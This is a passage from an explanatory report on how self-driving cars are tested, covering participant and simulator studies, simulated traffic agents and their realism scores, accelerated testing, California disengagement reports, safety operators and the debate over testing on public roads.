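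Each participant met the self-driving car 36 times, 12 each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. Ten participants drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Another 45 took part online, watching the start of each encounter and then choosing from a menu whether to yield or try to pass.

The car could slow people down at first, but this effect faded. By the end, the online participants chose to pass significantly more often than at the start, and those who drove got significantly further along the road. The roundabout was an exception online because participants had rarely yielded there even at the start, possibly thinking they had right of way.

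The researchers had the drivers practise without the automated car until they scored at an expert level, which makes growing skill at the simulator less likely to explain the results. The online results also count against that explanation, since choosing from a menu takes no steering skill. But the study had no comparison car, so it cannot show whether people would have grown just as bold with a human opponent who kept cutting in.

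These participants were learning to resist a pushy car, which is slightly different from exploiting one that always gives way. Sagheb and colleagues came closer to testing exploitation, using a small drone. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to build a tower of blocks while the drone kept crossing their path. Under one version of its controller, the drone always backed off when a person came within a fixed distance. As people got to know this version, they insisted on going first more often, and the drone spent more time reversing in the last eight crossings than in the first eight, though that increase was small enough to be chance.

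Another version of the drone varied the distance at which it backed off, so participants couldn't tell when it would yield. It spent significantly less time reversing. This fits the advice from *Sequential Chicken* that a machine should leave some doubt about whether it will give way. But a drone crossing a laboratory is a much weaker threat than a car, and the researchers had shown participants beforehand that they could walk near it comfortably.

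In a further driving study, 20 participants each met three controllers 60 times. Adding random noise to the Sadigh-type controller did not preserve its influence, and people still found ways round it. A controller that modelled how drivers adapt was still slowing them down on the highway and crossing ahead of them at the intersection after 30 encounters in each setting. Participants found this controller the hardest to predict and felt they had to change their own driving the most. The Delft study found a similar drawback, as participants there disliked a car they could not predict.

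People seem to respond to what they believe about a car as well as to how it drives. In several field and simulator experiments that Scarì and colleagues review, drivers followed automated cars more closely or accepted shorter gaps, often because they trusted the cars or expected them to be predictable. The merging drivers at Delft did not know that the highway car was automated, and they held back. A test that conceals the automation measures only the response to the car's movements, so it may miss risks that people take only because they recognise that the car is automated.

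Together, these studies make it likely that people will adjust to a machine whose behaviour they can predict, and that they can do so within a few dozen encounters. They do not provide a good estimate of how much pedestrians will adjust their behaviour on a real street.

### What scripted agents would have missed

Nobody seems to have published the most useful comparison, which would be to test one controller in the same encounters with scripted agents and then with real people, and count the failures that appeared only with people.

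In their early tests, Sadigh and colleagues compared real drivers with a simulated driver that followed the car's model of human driving exactly. The simulated driver reacted to the car rather than following a script. When the car merged in front of them, the real drivers slowed down as intended, but their behaviour did not match the simulated driver's. The model was therefore wrong in its details, though not by enough to spoil the manoeuvre.

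Sagheb and colleagues also tested the Sadigh-type controller against simulated drivers who could adapt. Each driver began by responding to the car. If the car had merged in front of the driver in more than three of their last six encounters, the driver started to act first and expected the car to respond. After a crash, the driver went back to responding. Over 100 encounters, this controller had significantly more collisions than the one that allowed for adaptation. Software agents can therefore expose the weakness if they are programmed to adapt in the right way. The researchers had already seen real people grow bolder. Agents programmed to respond the same way every time, as the controller assumed drivers would, could not have revealed the problem.

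The recordings from Delft would allow a low-effort version of the missing comparison. Researchers could take the paths participants drove when they met each other and replay them against the controller. Since replayed drivers do not make room, some of the collisions would be false alarms. The interesting cases would be any of the 11 real collisions that the replays failed to predict.

Until someone does this, the collisions in participant experiments are weak evidence that people must be present. The evidence about confusion and discomfort is stronger, because a scripted agent has no feelings or gaze to measure. But a driver's confusion is not in itself a failure of the ADS, and it affects safety mainly through what people do next. In the San Francisco freeway stop, a driver misjudged the gap while getting round a stationary Waymo. Similar misjudgements seem more likely if a car's movements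 make some drivers speed up and others hang back, as at Delft, although the Delft study did not measure that link.

People can also judge a test without taking part in the traffic. Birchler, Kombarabettu Mohammed and colleagues (2023), in *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, asked 50 participants to rate the safety of simulated drives, viewed on a screen and then through a headset. Simulated tests of this type often pass a car as long as it stays in its lane, so a car that ran a red light could pass. Participants' judgements depended partly on how complex the scene was and on whether they could control the car's speed. Developers can add an automatic check for red lights without human judges, who are more useful for noticing that such a check is missing or for finding faults that are hard to put into a rule, such as driving uncomfortably close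 to an obstacle.

All of these experiments used research controllers or programmed cars rather than a robotaxi company's ADS, so they cannot show which faults such companies' own tests miss.

### Would they behave like that in traffic?

The simulator at Delft was clearly harder, or less frightening, than a real road. Two participants collided in about 1.5% of their merges with each other. At that rate, someone who merged twice a day would have a collision about once a month. The headsets showed no rear-view mirrors, so participants had to turn their heads to see the other car, and they grew tired of doing so. Small network delays may also have shifted the cars' positions. These problems affected encounters with humans and with the controller alike, so comparing the controller with the human baseline can be informative even if neither collision rate is realistic.

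The lack of danger is harder to correct for. Martín Serrano, Fernández Llorca and colleagues (2022), in *Insertion of real agents behaviors in CARLA autonomous driving simulator*, tried an early version of the Alcalá system on six people. Most felt strongly that the virtual body was their own, but some felt no real threat from the car. The 18 people who used the later version rated the street 4.34 out of 5 for realism but did not find the car's braking threatening. As in the *Sequential Chicken* experiments, the lack of danger probably makes people bolder than they would be on a real street. A finding that people hold back, as the merging drivers did at Delft, is therefore more convincing.

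Researchers can directly measure how people's behaviour differs between real and virtual traffic. In *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (2024), Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues had 18 people cross in front of an automated car at a real crosswalk and in a virtual copy of it. They varied the car's driving style and whether it signalled its intentions on an external display, then compared participants' behaviour and survey answers. This is the right kind of check, but it can cover only encounters that are safe enough to stage with a real car. It remains unknown whether people in a headset behave realistically when a car is about to hit them, which is the situation researchers most need virtual reality to study.

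Small samples can easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose one person in 50 reacts to a hesitating car in a way its software cannot handle. A study with 20 participants has only a 33% chance of including such a person, while one with 520 is almost certain to include several. Running more trials with the same 20 people does not raise that chance. Sagheb and colleagues' final driving study collected 600 encounters with each controller in each setting. Some of its statistical tests treat these almost as though they came from 600 different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

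The samples are also narrow. At Delft, the average age was 26, and 14 of the 20 participants were men. In Sagheb and colleagues' final driving study, all 20 participants were of college age, 16 were men, and most had played racing games. People who know they are in a study may also drive more carefully or treat it as a game. The Delft team reduced one source of bias by concealing the controller, but participants still knew their driving was being recorded.

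Children and drunk adults are largely missing from these experiments, although they are among the people least likely to behave as a model of a sensible pedestrian would predict. Some impairments are easy to imitate. Sadigh and colleagues tested distracted drivers in a simulator, where mistakes could not cause a crash on a real road. Researchers could also give adults alcohol under supervision and have them cross a virtual street, but having them cross in front of a real automated car would be much harder to justify. An ethics board would be very unlikely to allow that test with a seven-year-old. A dummy can stand in for a child who runs out without looking, but not for one who sees the car slow down, hesitates, and then decides to cross.

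## Simulated people as substitutes for real ones

Testers can simulate a child who sees the car slow down, hesitates and then crosses, and they can repeat the test thousands of times without hurting anyone. The test's value depends on whether real children behave that way. Simulated road users are already good enough to expose many faults, including some that involve no human behaviour. But the usual way of checking whether they behave like real people provides little evidence about the rare conflicts in which someone could be injured.

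### Three ways to simulate the driver behind

Suppose a developer has a recording of a self-driving car cutting in 15 metres ahead of a woman driving at the same speed, 20 metres per second (about 45 miles an hour), after which both vehicles held their speed. With new software, the car instead brakes at 2 metres per second squared for three seconds after cutting in, because traffic ahead is slower. To find out whether this is safe, the developer has to simulate how the woman would respond to the braking.

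The simplest method is to replay the recording, in which she continues at 20 metres per second whatever the car does. The gap shrinks by 9 metres while the car brakes. The car is then 6 metres per second slower than she is, so she closes the remaining 6 metres in one more second and hits it. A real driver would have had four seconds to react to the brake lights, so this collision is probably a false alarm. Waymo's *Sim Agents*, the web page of a research competition, gives replayed drivers' inability to respond as a reason to build simulated road users that react. Ignoring every collision in which a replayed driver runs into the car would remove such false alarms, but it would also hide the cases in which the car really had braked too sharply.

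Another method is to calculate her behaviour from a formula. One of the best known is the Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000. It sets a driver's acceleration at each moment to

*a* × [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*D*/*s*)²], where *D* = *s*₀ + *vT* + *v*Δ*v*/(2√(*ab*)).

Here *v* is her speed, *v*₀ is the speed she would choose on an empty road, and *a* is the hardest she normally accelerates. The actual gap to the car ahead is *s*, and the gap she wants is *D*, which consists of a minimum distance *s*₀, the distance she covers in a following time *T*, and an extra allowance if she is closing on the car ahead at speed Δ*v*. The allowance is smaller when *b*, the braking she is comfortable with, is larger. On an empty road she speeds up until she reaches *v*₀, and when the gap is much smaller than she wants, the last term makes her brake.

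Suppose *v*₀ is 25 metres per second, *T* is one second, *s*₀ is 2 metres, and *a* and *b* are both 1.5 metres per second squared. When the car cuts in, the simulated driver's desired gap is 22 metres but the actual gap is 15, so the formula gives an acceleration of 1.5 × (1 − 0.41 − 2.15), or about −2.3 metres per second squared. She starts braking at once and never gets closer than about 14 metres. This avoids the false alarm, but the formula would have made her brake just as hard in the original encounter, where the real woman held her speed. The simulated driver also reacts instantly and never looks away. A real driver who looked away for four seconds would hit the car as the replayed one did, so a test that uses only the formula could give false confidence.

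The developer can also train a model on recordings of traffic. Such a model typically takes the road map and everyone's recent movements, estimates how likely each next movement is, uses those probabilities to pick one at random, and repeats this for the next moment. In 32 runs, the woman might brake in most, change lanes in a few and react late in one. That variety is the main attraction of learned agents. However, they have learned only from how drivers behaved around the recorded vehicles. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that matching recordings well does not show that a learned simulator remains accurate once the ADS departs from the recorded path.

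The way traffic is simulated may affect which driving software looks safest. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) therefore tests five planners against several kinds of simulated traffic, including drivers that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, drivers that learned from data, and agents that a tester can set to be cautious or aggressive. The aggressive agents tend to drive faster and overtake more, although in some scenes the agents do not behave as set.

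### How realistic is the traffic?

The most widely used measure of realism comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, the competition that Waymo's page describes. Entrants receive one second of recorded traffic and must simulate 32 versions of the next eight seconds. Because only one future actually happened, the organisers use the simulations to estimate how probable it was. If 40% of a driver's simulated speeds at a given moment fall in the same narrow band as her real speed, the speed score at that moment is 0.4. The overall score is a weighted average of scores for movement (such as speed and acceleration), interaction (such as collisions and distance to the nearest road user), and how well everyone keeps to the road and obeys traffic lights.

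Waymo did not hold a formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open, according to its *Challenges*. In July 2026, *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) listed scores under the latest rules, from 2025. A learned model called SMART-R1 scored 0.7855, while having everyone continue at constant velocity scored 0.3985.

A perfect copy of human driving does not score 1. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse submitted 32 copies of what really happened next in each scene, using only scenes with no recorded collisions or departures from the road, and got 0.82. By that standard, SMART-R1 is close to the maximum, though it was not scored on the same scenes.

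Cornelisse also found that the score can penalise good driving. Collisions and leaving the road make up half of the score. In a sample of 5,000 scenes, 4.2% of the recorded paths included a collision and 16.3% left the road. The recordings show ordinary driving, so these events are almost certainly labelling errors. A simulated driver that copied the recorded people exactly, except for these events, scored only 0.72, which would have placed it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) similarly reports that the learned model with the highest realism score in its comparison, 0.755, had a worse collision rate than the alternatives.

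The score also ignores timing. It compares which speeds and accelerations occur during the eight seconds, but not when, so a driver who brakes late can score about as well as one who brakes promptly. If the woman behind the self-driving car copies its braking exactly but after a delay, each second of delay shortens her 15-metre gap by 6 metres, and she hits the car if she delays for more than two and a half seconds.

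Even a score without these flaws would be a poor measure of how a model handles rare conflicts, because it is an average. Suppose one scene in 10,000 contains a serious conflict, and a model scores zero in those scenes and 0.78 in all the others. Its average would be 0.7799. Nobody comparing leaderboard entries would notice the difference from 0.78, although the model would be useless for the scenes that a safety test is mainly about. Scoring conflicts separately would help, but that requires recordings of many real conflicts, and the competition's data contain hardly any collisions.

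Eight seconds is also very short. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) extended the simulations to 60 seconds. At that length, one learned model had a collision rate of 0.25, another had 0.0035, and SUMO, a traffic simulator that does not learn from data, had 0.0047. Low collision rates in long simulations can also mislead. *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) points out that some simulators do not keep adding new road users as others leave. The streets then empty, which leaves fewer chances to collide and improves the scores for interaction.

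### Making dangerous encounters more common

Realistic traffic is mostly uneventful, so most of the time spent simulating it is wasted. Accelerated testing makes dangerous behaviour more common and then corrects the results for that change. This correction is the basis of importance sampling, a standard statistical method.

Suppose one driver in 100,000 cuts in dangerously, and the tested car fails to avoid a collision in 5% of those cases. The true collision rate is then one in two million encounters. In simulation, a tester makes one driver in ten cut in dangerously, so 10,000 encounters produce about 1,000 dangerous cut-ins and 50 collisions. Because dangerous cut-ins are now 10,000 times more common, the tester counts each collision as 1/10,000 of a collision. This gives an estimate of 50/10,000 collisions in 10,000 encounters, or one in two million, which matches the true rate. With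 dangerous cut-ins at their real frequency, the tester would have needed 100 million encounters to see 50 collisions.

Real traffic is harder because a dangerous encounter develops over many small decisions by several drivers. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to decide when a simulated driver should do something dangerous. The simulated drivers otherwise behave like people in recorded traffic. Most moments in a drive don't affect safety, and a network that trains on all of them learns very little. The researchers therefore removed those moments from the training data and connected the critical ones. They reported that their tests were 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary simulated driving, with no bias in the estimated crash rate.

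They also tried the method with a real automated car on test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. IEEE Spectrum's *Self-Driving Cars Learn About Road Hazards Through Augmented Reality* describes an earlier set-up of this kind at the University of Michigan, in which a real car drove on an empty track and received the positions of virtual vehicles by radio ten times a second. Researchers could send a virtual driver through a red light in front of the car as often as they liked. This tests the car's brakes and decisions but not its ability to detect other vehicles, because it is sent their positions.

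The speed-up does not make the simulated drivers more realistic. In the example, the tester has to know that one driver in 100,000 cuts in dangerously, but people may act differently around self-driving cars, as in the crossing game. The claim that the fast test is unbiased means only that it gives the same result as a slow test with the same simulated drivers.

A 2026 study applied related methods to a commercial system. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the software of an automated truck in a simulated highway encounter in which another vehicle cuts in. At each moment they added a random error to the position at which the truck perceived that vehicle. Along the road, the error had a standard deviation of 1 metre plus 2% of the distance. In 2,000 ordinary random runs, the truck never crashed.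 (By the rule of three, that shows only that it would crash in fewer than about one run in 670.)

The researchers then used two methods that learn which errors cause collisions. Adaptive stress testing rewards a learning program for causing collisions with errors that are as likely as possible. It produced a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. Diffusion-based failure sampling repeatedly keeps the most dangerous errors and trains a generator to produce more like them. It produced collisions in only 3.1% of 300 runs, but they were more varied and came from much more plausible errors. Both methods first needed 1,000 training runs, which the comparison with 2,000 random runs leaves out, although collisions already occurred during that training. Each collision in the final runs cost about 2 cents in computing with the first method and 52 cents with the second.

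The second method found nine collisions. The researchers judged that four were physically unavoidable by the end and attributed the other five to the planner. They could not estimate how often such collisions would happen on a highway, because their error model was a worst case that a sensor might be required to meet, not a measurement of a real sensor. The search found these failures in a highly reliable system by varying only what the truck perceived, without changing the other driver's behaviour. This counts against the idea that testers need people to behave surprisingly in order to find surprising failures.

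### What 235 studies compared with reality

Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed 235 studies of the reality gap. Of these, 109 deal with how realistic the scenarios and road users are, and 105 deal with perception (a study can count towards both). Of those 109, 50 concern general traffic and only 12 concern pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

The survey sorts the main measurements into four families: what the sensors and perception software output, how the ADS behaves, how the vehicle moves, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies used measurements from more than one family, nine from at least three, and three from all four. This matters because an error in one part of a simulation does not always change the result of a test. A more realistic camera image might make no difference to whether the car stops, while a delay of a tenth of a second could turn a pass into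 a failure. Measuring only the image cannot show whether it affects the result, though measuring several things does not by itself establish the link either.

The survey does not count how many studies used live people as the other road users, but the number appears to be small. Three studies used a human-in-the-loop method to narrow the reality gap, and one placed a real pedestrian in a mixed-reality test. Only one compared people's behaviour in real and virtual settings. Many more have road users that the survey classes as "real", but this can mean recordings, which cannot react. The survey covers only research on the reality gap, so it may miss other relevant experiments with participants. Even so, researchers have put much more effort into making simulated traffic look right than into checking it against people who are free to respond.

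### Failures that need no people

The strongest evidence against the need for real people comes from faults that appear in very simple traffic. Li and colleagues tested eight open autopilots using only scripted traffic. Besides failing easier versions of tests they had passed, most did not always show what the researchers call determinacy, which means that a car able to complete a manoeuvre from its starting position can also complete it when the test begins halfway through. The unexpected stops that Liu and colleagues found in Autoware also occurred in simulated traffic.

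Interaction failures can also occur without people. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* gives an example in which an automated car safely avoids a scripted one. When a second automated car replaces the scripted one, with the same start and destination, the two collide because each changes its path in response to the other. The paper's method, EVITA, searches for encounters like this. It starts with random traffic scenes in which the same driving software controls every car, and counts how often the cars change their plans because of each other or because of traffic lights and signs. It favours scenes with many varied reactions and few cars, then alters and combines them to make new ones.

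EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 types when testing an open-source version of Baidu's Apollo software on a simulated street block from Sunnyvale, California. An earlier tool, DoppelTest, found 30 collisions of four types. EVITA also found more speeding and running of red lights. Some of these collisions might not happen with real vehicles, since about three in eight of the simulated failures that Fremont and colleagues staged on a track did not recur there. But encounters between self-driving cars will become more common and more important as robotaxi fleets grow. Simulation suits these encounters better than encounters with people, because a tester can run the other car's actual software instead of a model of it.

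These results weaken but do not refute the claim that tests without people miss the important failures, because Warner's truck, Li's autopilots and EVITA's colliding cars all failed for reasons unrelated to human behaviour. EVITA's example even supports part of the argument for testing with people, since the problem appeared with a car that reacted but not with a scripted one. In this case, though, software was enough to provide the reactions.

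### Can simulation discover new human behaviour?

Recombining familiar behaviour can be very useful, because a crash like the one in Tempe can come from an unusual combination of ordinary details. EVITA takes about 30 seconds to generate and run a scene in its simpler simulator. At that speed, it could run the 1,024 versions of the Tempe crossing in less than nine hours, while a track crew would need 52 nights.

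Simulated agents can also behave in ways that nobody has recorded. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* describes agents that learned to drive through self-play, practising among copies of themselves. Their movements came from trial and error rather than from recordings. They scored 0.68 for realism without guidance from human data and 0.725 with it. A developer could similarly reward simulated pedestrians for crossing quickly and unhurt. They would probably learn to step straight out in front of a car that always yields, even if no pedestrian in the training data had ever done so.

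This would be a prediction about people, and it could be wrong. It depends on how much the developer assumed pedestrians care about saving a few seconds, and on whether real pedestrians can tell that a car is automated. Self-play may also produce tricks that no person would try. In Sagheb and colleagues' work, the simulated drivers that learned to resist a pushy car were convincing because real participants had already done the same. Simulation can suggest new behaviour for testers to look for, but testers have to observe people to learn whether and how often they do it. They need that frequency to estimate a crash rate from an accelerated test.

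A simulation also limits what its people can do. In Waymo's competition, cars, pedestrians and cyclists are boxes that move and turn. They cannot wave, point or look at the car, and the simulation leaves out anyone who first appears after it has started. Such a test might therefore have left out the girl in Santa Monica who got out of a car and ran across the road. It also could not have included the teenager in Scottsdale opening a door at 35 miles an hour, because the simulated cars have no doors.

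## Public-road testing and the people exposed to it

The best reason for testing on public roads is that they include the car doors, hand signals and latecomers that simulations leave out. But this testing also exposes people who never agreed to take part. It can show how people respond to an automated driving system (ADS), but the best-known official records, from California, are too inconsistent to establish how often people cause failures. Safety operators, whose job is to protect the public, probably become less reliable as the cars improve.

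### From a human driver to an empty car

Developers usually reach driverless service in stages, and people outside the car respond to something different in each.

| Stage | What people outside the car respond to | What it can reveal about them | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual data collection | A human driver | How they usually move, and how well software forecasts it | Their response to an ADS |
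| Supervised driving | An ADS with a person at the wheel | Their response to how the ADS drives | What would have followed each takeover |
| Driverless testing | An ADS with nobody at the wheel | Their response to the missing driver | Rare behaviour and slow changes in habit |
| Driverless service | The same cars in much larger numbers | Rare behaviour and changing habits | How people in the next city will respond |

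Engineers can test prediction software in a car that a person is driving. The software forecasts where each pedestrian will be in three seconds, and the engineers then check the forecasts against what the pedestrians did. This adds almost no risk to ordinary driving, but it cannot show how the same pedestrians would respond to an ADS.

*How safe is testing of autonomous cars on public roads?* (Evans, 2019) describes HumanDrive, a British project in which a self-driving Nissan Leaf drove a route with a safety operator aboard and a human driver then repeated the journey. Engineers compared the two drives in a digital copy of the roads. One of the project's managers said that meeting cyclists and overtaking them safely was a key challenge. But the self-driving car and the human driver would have met different cyclists, so a difference in how they overtook might not come from the ADS.

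California has written the stages into law. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's new testing rules, requires a company to test its cars first in controlled conditions that resemble the intended operating domain "as closely as practicable". The company must then drive 50,000 miles on public roads with a test driver before it can apply to test without one. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), it must drive another 50,000 miles without a driver before it can apply to run a commercial service. For heavy trucks, each requirement is 500,000 miles.

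If a car drives 50,000 miles without a particular kind of failure, the rule of three shows only that the failure happens less than about once every 17,000 miles. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's does, could still have up to about 240 such failures a week.

A company already testing without drivers must drive 25,000 more supervised miles if it makes any of seven changes, such as adding a new area or type of road. A new software release is not one of the seven, but one release made Waymo's cars start driving past stopped school buses, even though the area and road types had not changed.

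### What disengagement reports recorded

A disengagement occurs when the safety operator takes over or the automated driving system (ADS) hands back control. For more than a decade, California required companies to report each disengagement that involved a technical failure or a safety concern. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) sorts the reports for 2022 and 2023 by cause. Among disengagements with a known cause, prediction accounted for about 24%, planning for 21%, perception and general system faults for 17% each, control for 11%, and localization for 9%. The remaining 1% had causes outside the ADS. The most common specific problem was a wrong estimate of how another road user would behave or move.

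Other people's behaviour was therefore the largest single source of trouble, but most reports described other problems. The true share is probably above 24%, because some planning errors also involve people, such as when a car forecasts a cyclist's path correctly but then passes too close. An older, higher figure of 42% comes from John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog, an American advocacy group. He wrote in Automotive Testing Technology International in 2018 that 44 of Cruise's 105 latest disengagements involved failures to respond properly to other drivers.

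These shares partly reflect what worried the operators. Human drivers started 86% of the disengagements that Khan and colleagues studied, sometimes only as a precaution, and nobody can observe what the ADS would have done next. The descriptions are also poor. Only 4% of the reports had distinct wording, so most of the analysis rests on stock phrases that companies reused. An earlier study that Khan and colleagues review began with nearly 160,000 disengagements from 2014 to 2018 and discarded about 147,000 of them, which came from two companies that had labelled every human intervention only as "operator takeover".

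Sensor recordings could help identify causes more reliably. *DRARL* (2025) presents a method that compares each nearby object's movement with past traffic to find when something unusual began. In one disengagement it identified when a pedestrian sped up, and in another when a vehicle that should have stayed in its lane began to overtake. It also correctly recognised 92.5% of the moments in which nothing around the car explained the takeover, and 99.7% when it considered only objects within 20 metres. However, because the method looks for unusual behaviour, it will tend to miss cases in which a person did something ordinary and the ADS still made a mistake.

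Comparing companies is even less reliable. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* gives these figures for the year to November 2025.

| Company | Test miles in California | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The gap between Zoox and Waymo is too large to be chance, but it doesn't necessarily mean that Zoox's cars were three times as good. The totals leave out driving under a commercial permit, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), which warns that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Waymo's commercial service covers its most familiar streets, so it was presumably using its test cars to try new roads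 or new software. Companies also apply different standards. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) calls the measure messy because "different teams report different things".

Waymo's history is a good reason to distrust miles per disengagement as a measure. Its cars averaged 13,219 miles per disengagement in the reports that Claims Journal (2020) covered, and 19,234 in 2025, an improvement of only 45%. Over those years Waymo grew into a service giving hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week, so a good measure of what its cars could do would have risen far more. A company can also improve its figure by testing on easy streets or by telling its operators to wait longer before taking over, and waiting longer puts the public at greater risk.

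The state has now abandoned these reports. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they mixed precautionary takeovers with real failures. Companies must instead submit monthly reports of cases where a test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the automated driving system from driving reliably. They must describe the cause in plain language, and one of the set categories is "actions of other road users".

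That category could eventually supply the official count that this dispute lacks, but the word "malfunction" may exclude many relevant cases. If a car misjudges a hesitant pedestrian and the operator brakes, the company could argue that the software made a mistake but did not malfunction.

Another new report leaves companies less discretion. They must record every time the ADS brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second, along with what the system identified as the reason for braking. The options include another vehicle, a vulnerable road user and no recognised object, so the reports should help separate responses to people from false alarms. But they cover only roads with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or more. The Santa Monica street where a Waymo hit a schoolgirl had a limit of 25, as do many streets where cars encounter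 pedestrians.

### The person behind the wheel

Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are bad at watching for rare events. In one experiment, Norman Mackworth had people spend two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial and reporting its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour.

His observers had something to report every few minutes. Suppose a safety operator supervises 120 miles of driving per shift. At Waymo's 2025 average, the operator would have one reportable disengagement every 160 shifts, or about once in eight months of work. At Zoox's average, it would be once in two years. Operators also take over for reasons that companies did not have to report, so they intervene more often than these figures suggest, but they do so less often as the software improves.

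A better self-driving car can be more dangerous to test if its operator pays less attention. In a hypothetical example, a crude prototype needs its operator to intervene every 1,000 miles. The frequent trouble keeps the operator alert, so only one needed intervention in 1,000 is missed, or one every million miles. A better car needs intervention only every 20,000 miles, but its bored operator misses one in 20, or one every 400,000 miles.

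How quickly real operators' attention falls is uncertain, and most of them evidently do their job. In the federal analysis of rear-end crashes, another driver had hit the test car in all 156 cases with an operator aboard and the ADS engaged. But the failures that have become public are serious. Uber's operator in Tempe was watching a television show. In Atlanta in January 2026, a May Mobility operator fell asleep with a hand resting on the wheel, which kept the ADS from steering and made matters worse than having no operator. Understanding AI reports that the operator went to hospital, but a pedestrian could as easily have been standing where the fire hydrant was.

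California requires test drivers to have a good driving record and complete the company's training, which must include practice in recovering from hazardous situations. The sections of its rules on test drivers limit working hours only for heavy trucks. A company that uses remote drivers must describe how it assesses and reduces their fatigue, but the sections on test drivers don't require this for the person sitting in a test car, who may have less to do.

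### Injuries to test drivers

Test drivers face risks too. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports that TechCrunch obtained federal workplace-safety data showing at least 24 injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025. The injuries included whiplash and sprains. A steering wheel spun and caught one driver's hand when a Waymo unexpectedly reversed. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* attributes 11 of the 2025 injuries to Transdev, a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo.

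The causes were mixed. One Waymo braked so hard for children in its path that its test driver missed 175 days of work, though the ADS may have done the right thing. Another driver, in Phoenix, missed more than 150 days after unexplained braking. Zoox drivers said their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026, often because the system had detected something that was not there. These false detections are ADS failures that can happen even when nobody outside the car behaves unusually.

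Federal crash reports usually leave out cases where a car brakes violently and hits nothing, even if the braking badly injures the person inside. The driver behind may have come close to a collision, so these injuries are also a sign of risk to other people. A test on an empty track could reveal many of the false alarms that cause such braking, and a motion sensor in the seat could measure how violent the braking is without hurting an operator.

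### The dispute over consent and delay

Supporters of road testing argue, as Urmson and Gerdes did at the US government panel in 2020, that developers can't find out how wrong their models are without testing them in real traffic. Reason Foundation adds that banning road tests until detailed technical standards exist could delay those standards, because American agencies generally adopt standards that engineers have already written, and engineers need experience from the road to write them.

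Critics object that the people these cars encounter never agreed to take part in the tests. Simpson called them "human guinea pigs", and Consumer Watchdog used much the same phrase in 2026 about Nuro's planned robotaxi service with Uber. In California, a company that wants to test without drivers must notify local authorities in writing of the roads, dates, hours and number of vehicles, but it does not need their agreement. It must also be able to pay at least $5 million in damages, which can compensate people after an injury but gives them no say in the testing beforehand.

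Supporters can reply that nobody asks pedestrians to consent to learner drivers either. Individual consent is impossible on a public street, so elected governments decide which risks are acceptable and set conditions. This is a good answer to the demand that everyone must agree, but it makes the conditions much more important, because a company can put the same untested software in hundreds of cars, while a learner is one driver with limited time on the road. Simpson accepted supervised testing if the companies were completely open about it, but he objected to driverless deployment without enforceable safety standards.

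The other main argument for road testing is that delay leads to more deaths. In eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin compares Waymo's results to a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works too well to withhold. The evidence for Waymo is strong. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that the insurance institute's study found Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Zipper (2026) answered "We Don't Know" in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that January, six months before the institute's study came out.

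The medical comparison also supports the critics. Drug trials begin with a few consenting volunteers, and a good result for one drug is no reason to prescribe a different one. Similarly, Waymo's record is weak evidence that a newcomer's prototype is safe, and Axios notes that companies report their data too inconsistently for anyone to compare their safety claims.

Delay would also do less direct harm than the argument implies. Waymo was driving about 200 million miles a year in mid-2026. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause a little over two deaths in that distance. Stopping the whole service for a year would therefore lead to about two deaths, along with many more injuries.

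Supporters reasonably reply that a delay now may also postpone everything that follows. If self-driving cars would eventually save 10,000 lives a year, reaching that point a year later would mean 10,000 more deaths. But a crash can also cause delay, as when California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. A company that wants to deploy its cars sooner therefore also has reason to test carefully.

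Michael DeKort, a former systems engineer who worked on defence and flight simulation, makes a more radical criticism. He told Evans in 2019 that road testing will never expose a car to enough situations, because it would have to go through many accidents to learn how to avoid them. He also argued that an operator who suddenly has to take over doesn't have time to understand what is happening. In his view, developers should use aerospace-grade simulators, which model vehicles, sensors and road surfaces more accurately than software based on computer games. DeKort had founded a company to sell such technology, at up to £2 million per simulator. But he had also won public service awards for trying to expose what he said were serious flaws in equipment that Lockheed Martin, then his employer, was installing in US coastguard vessels.

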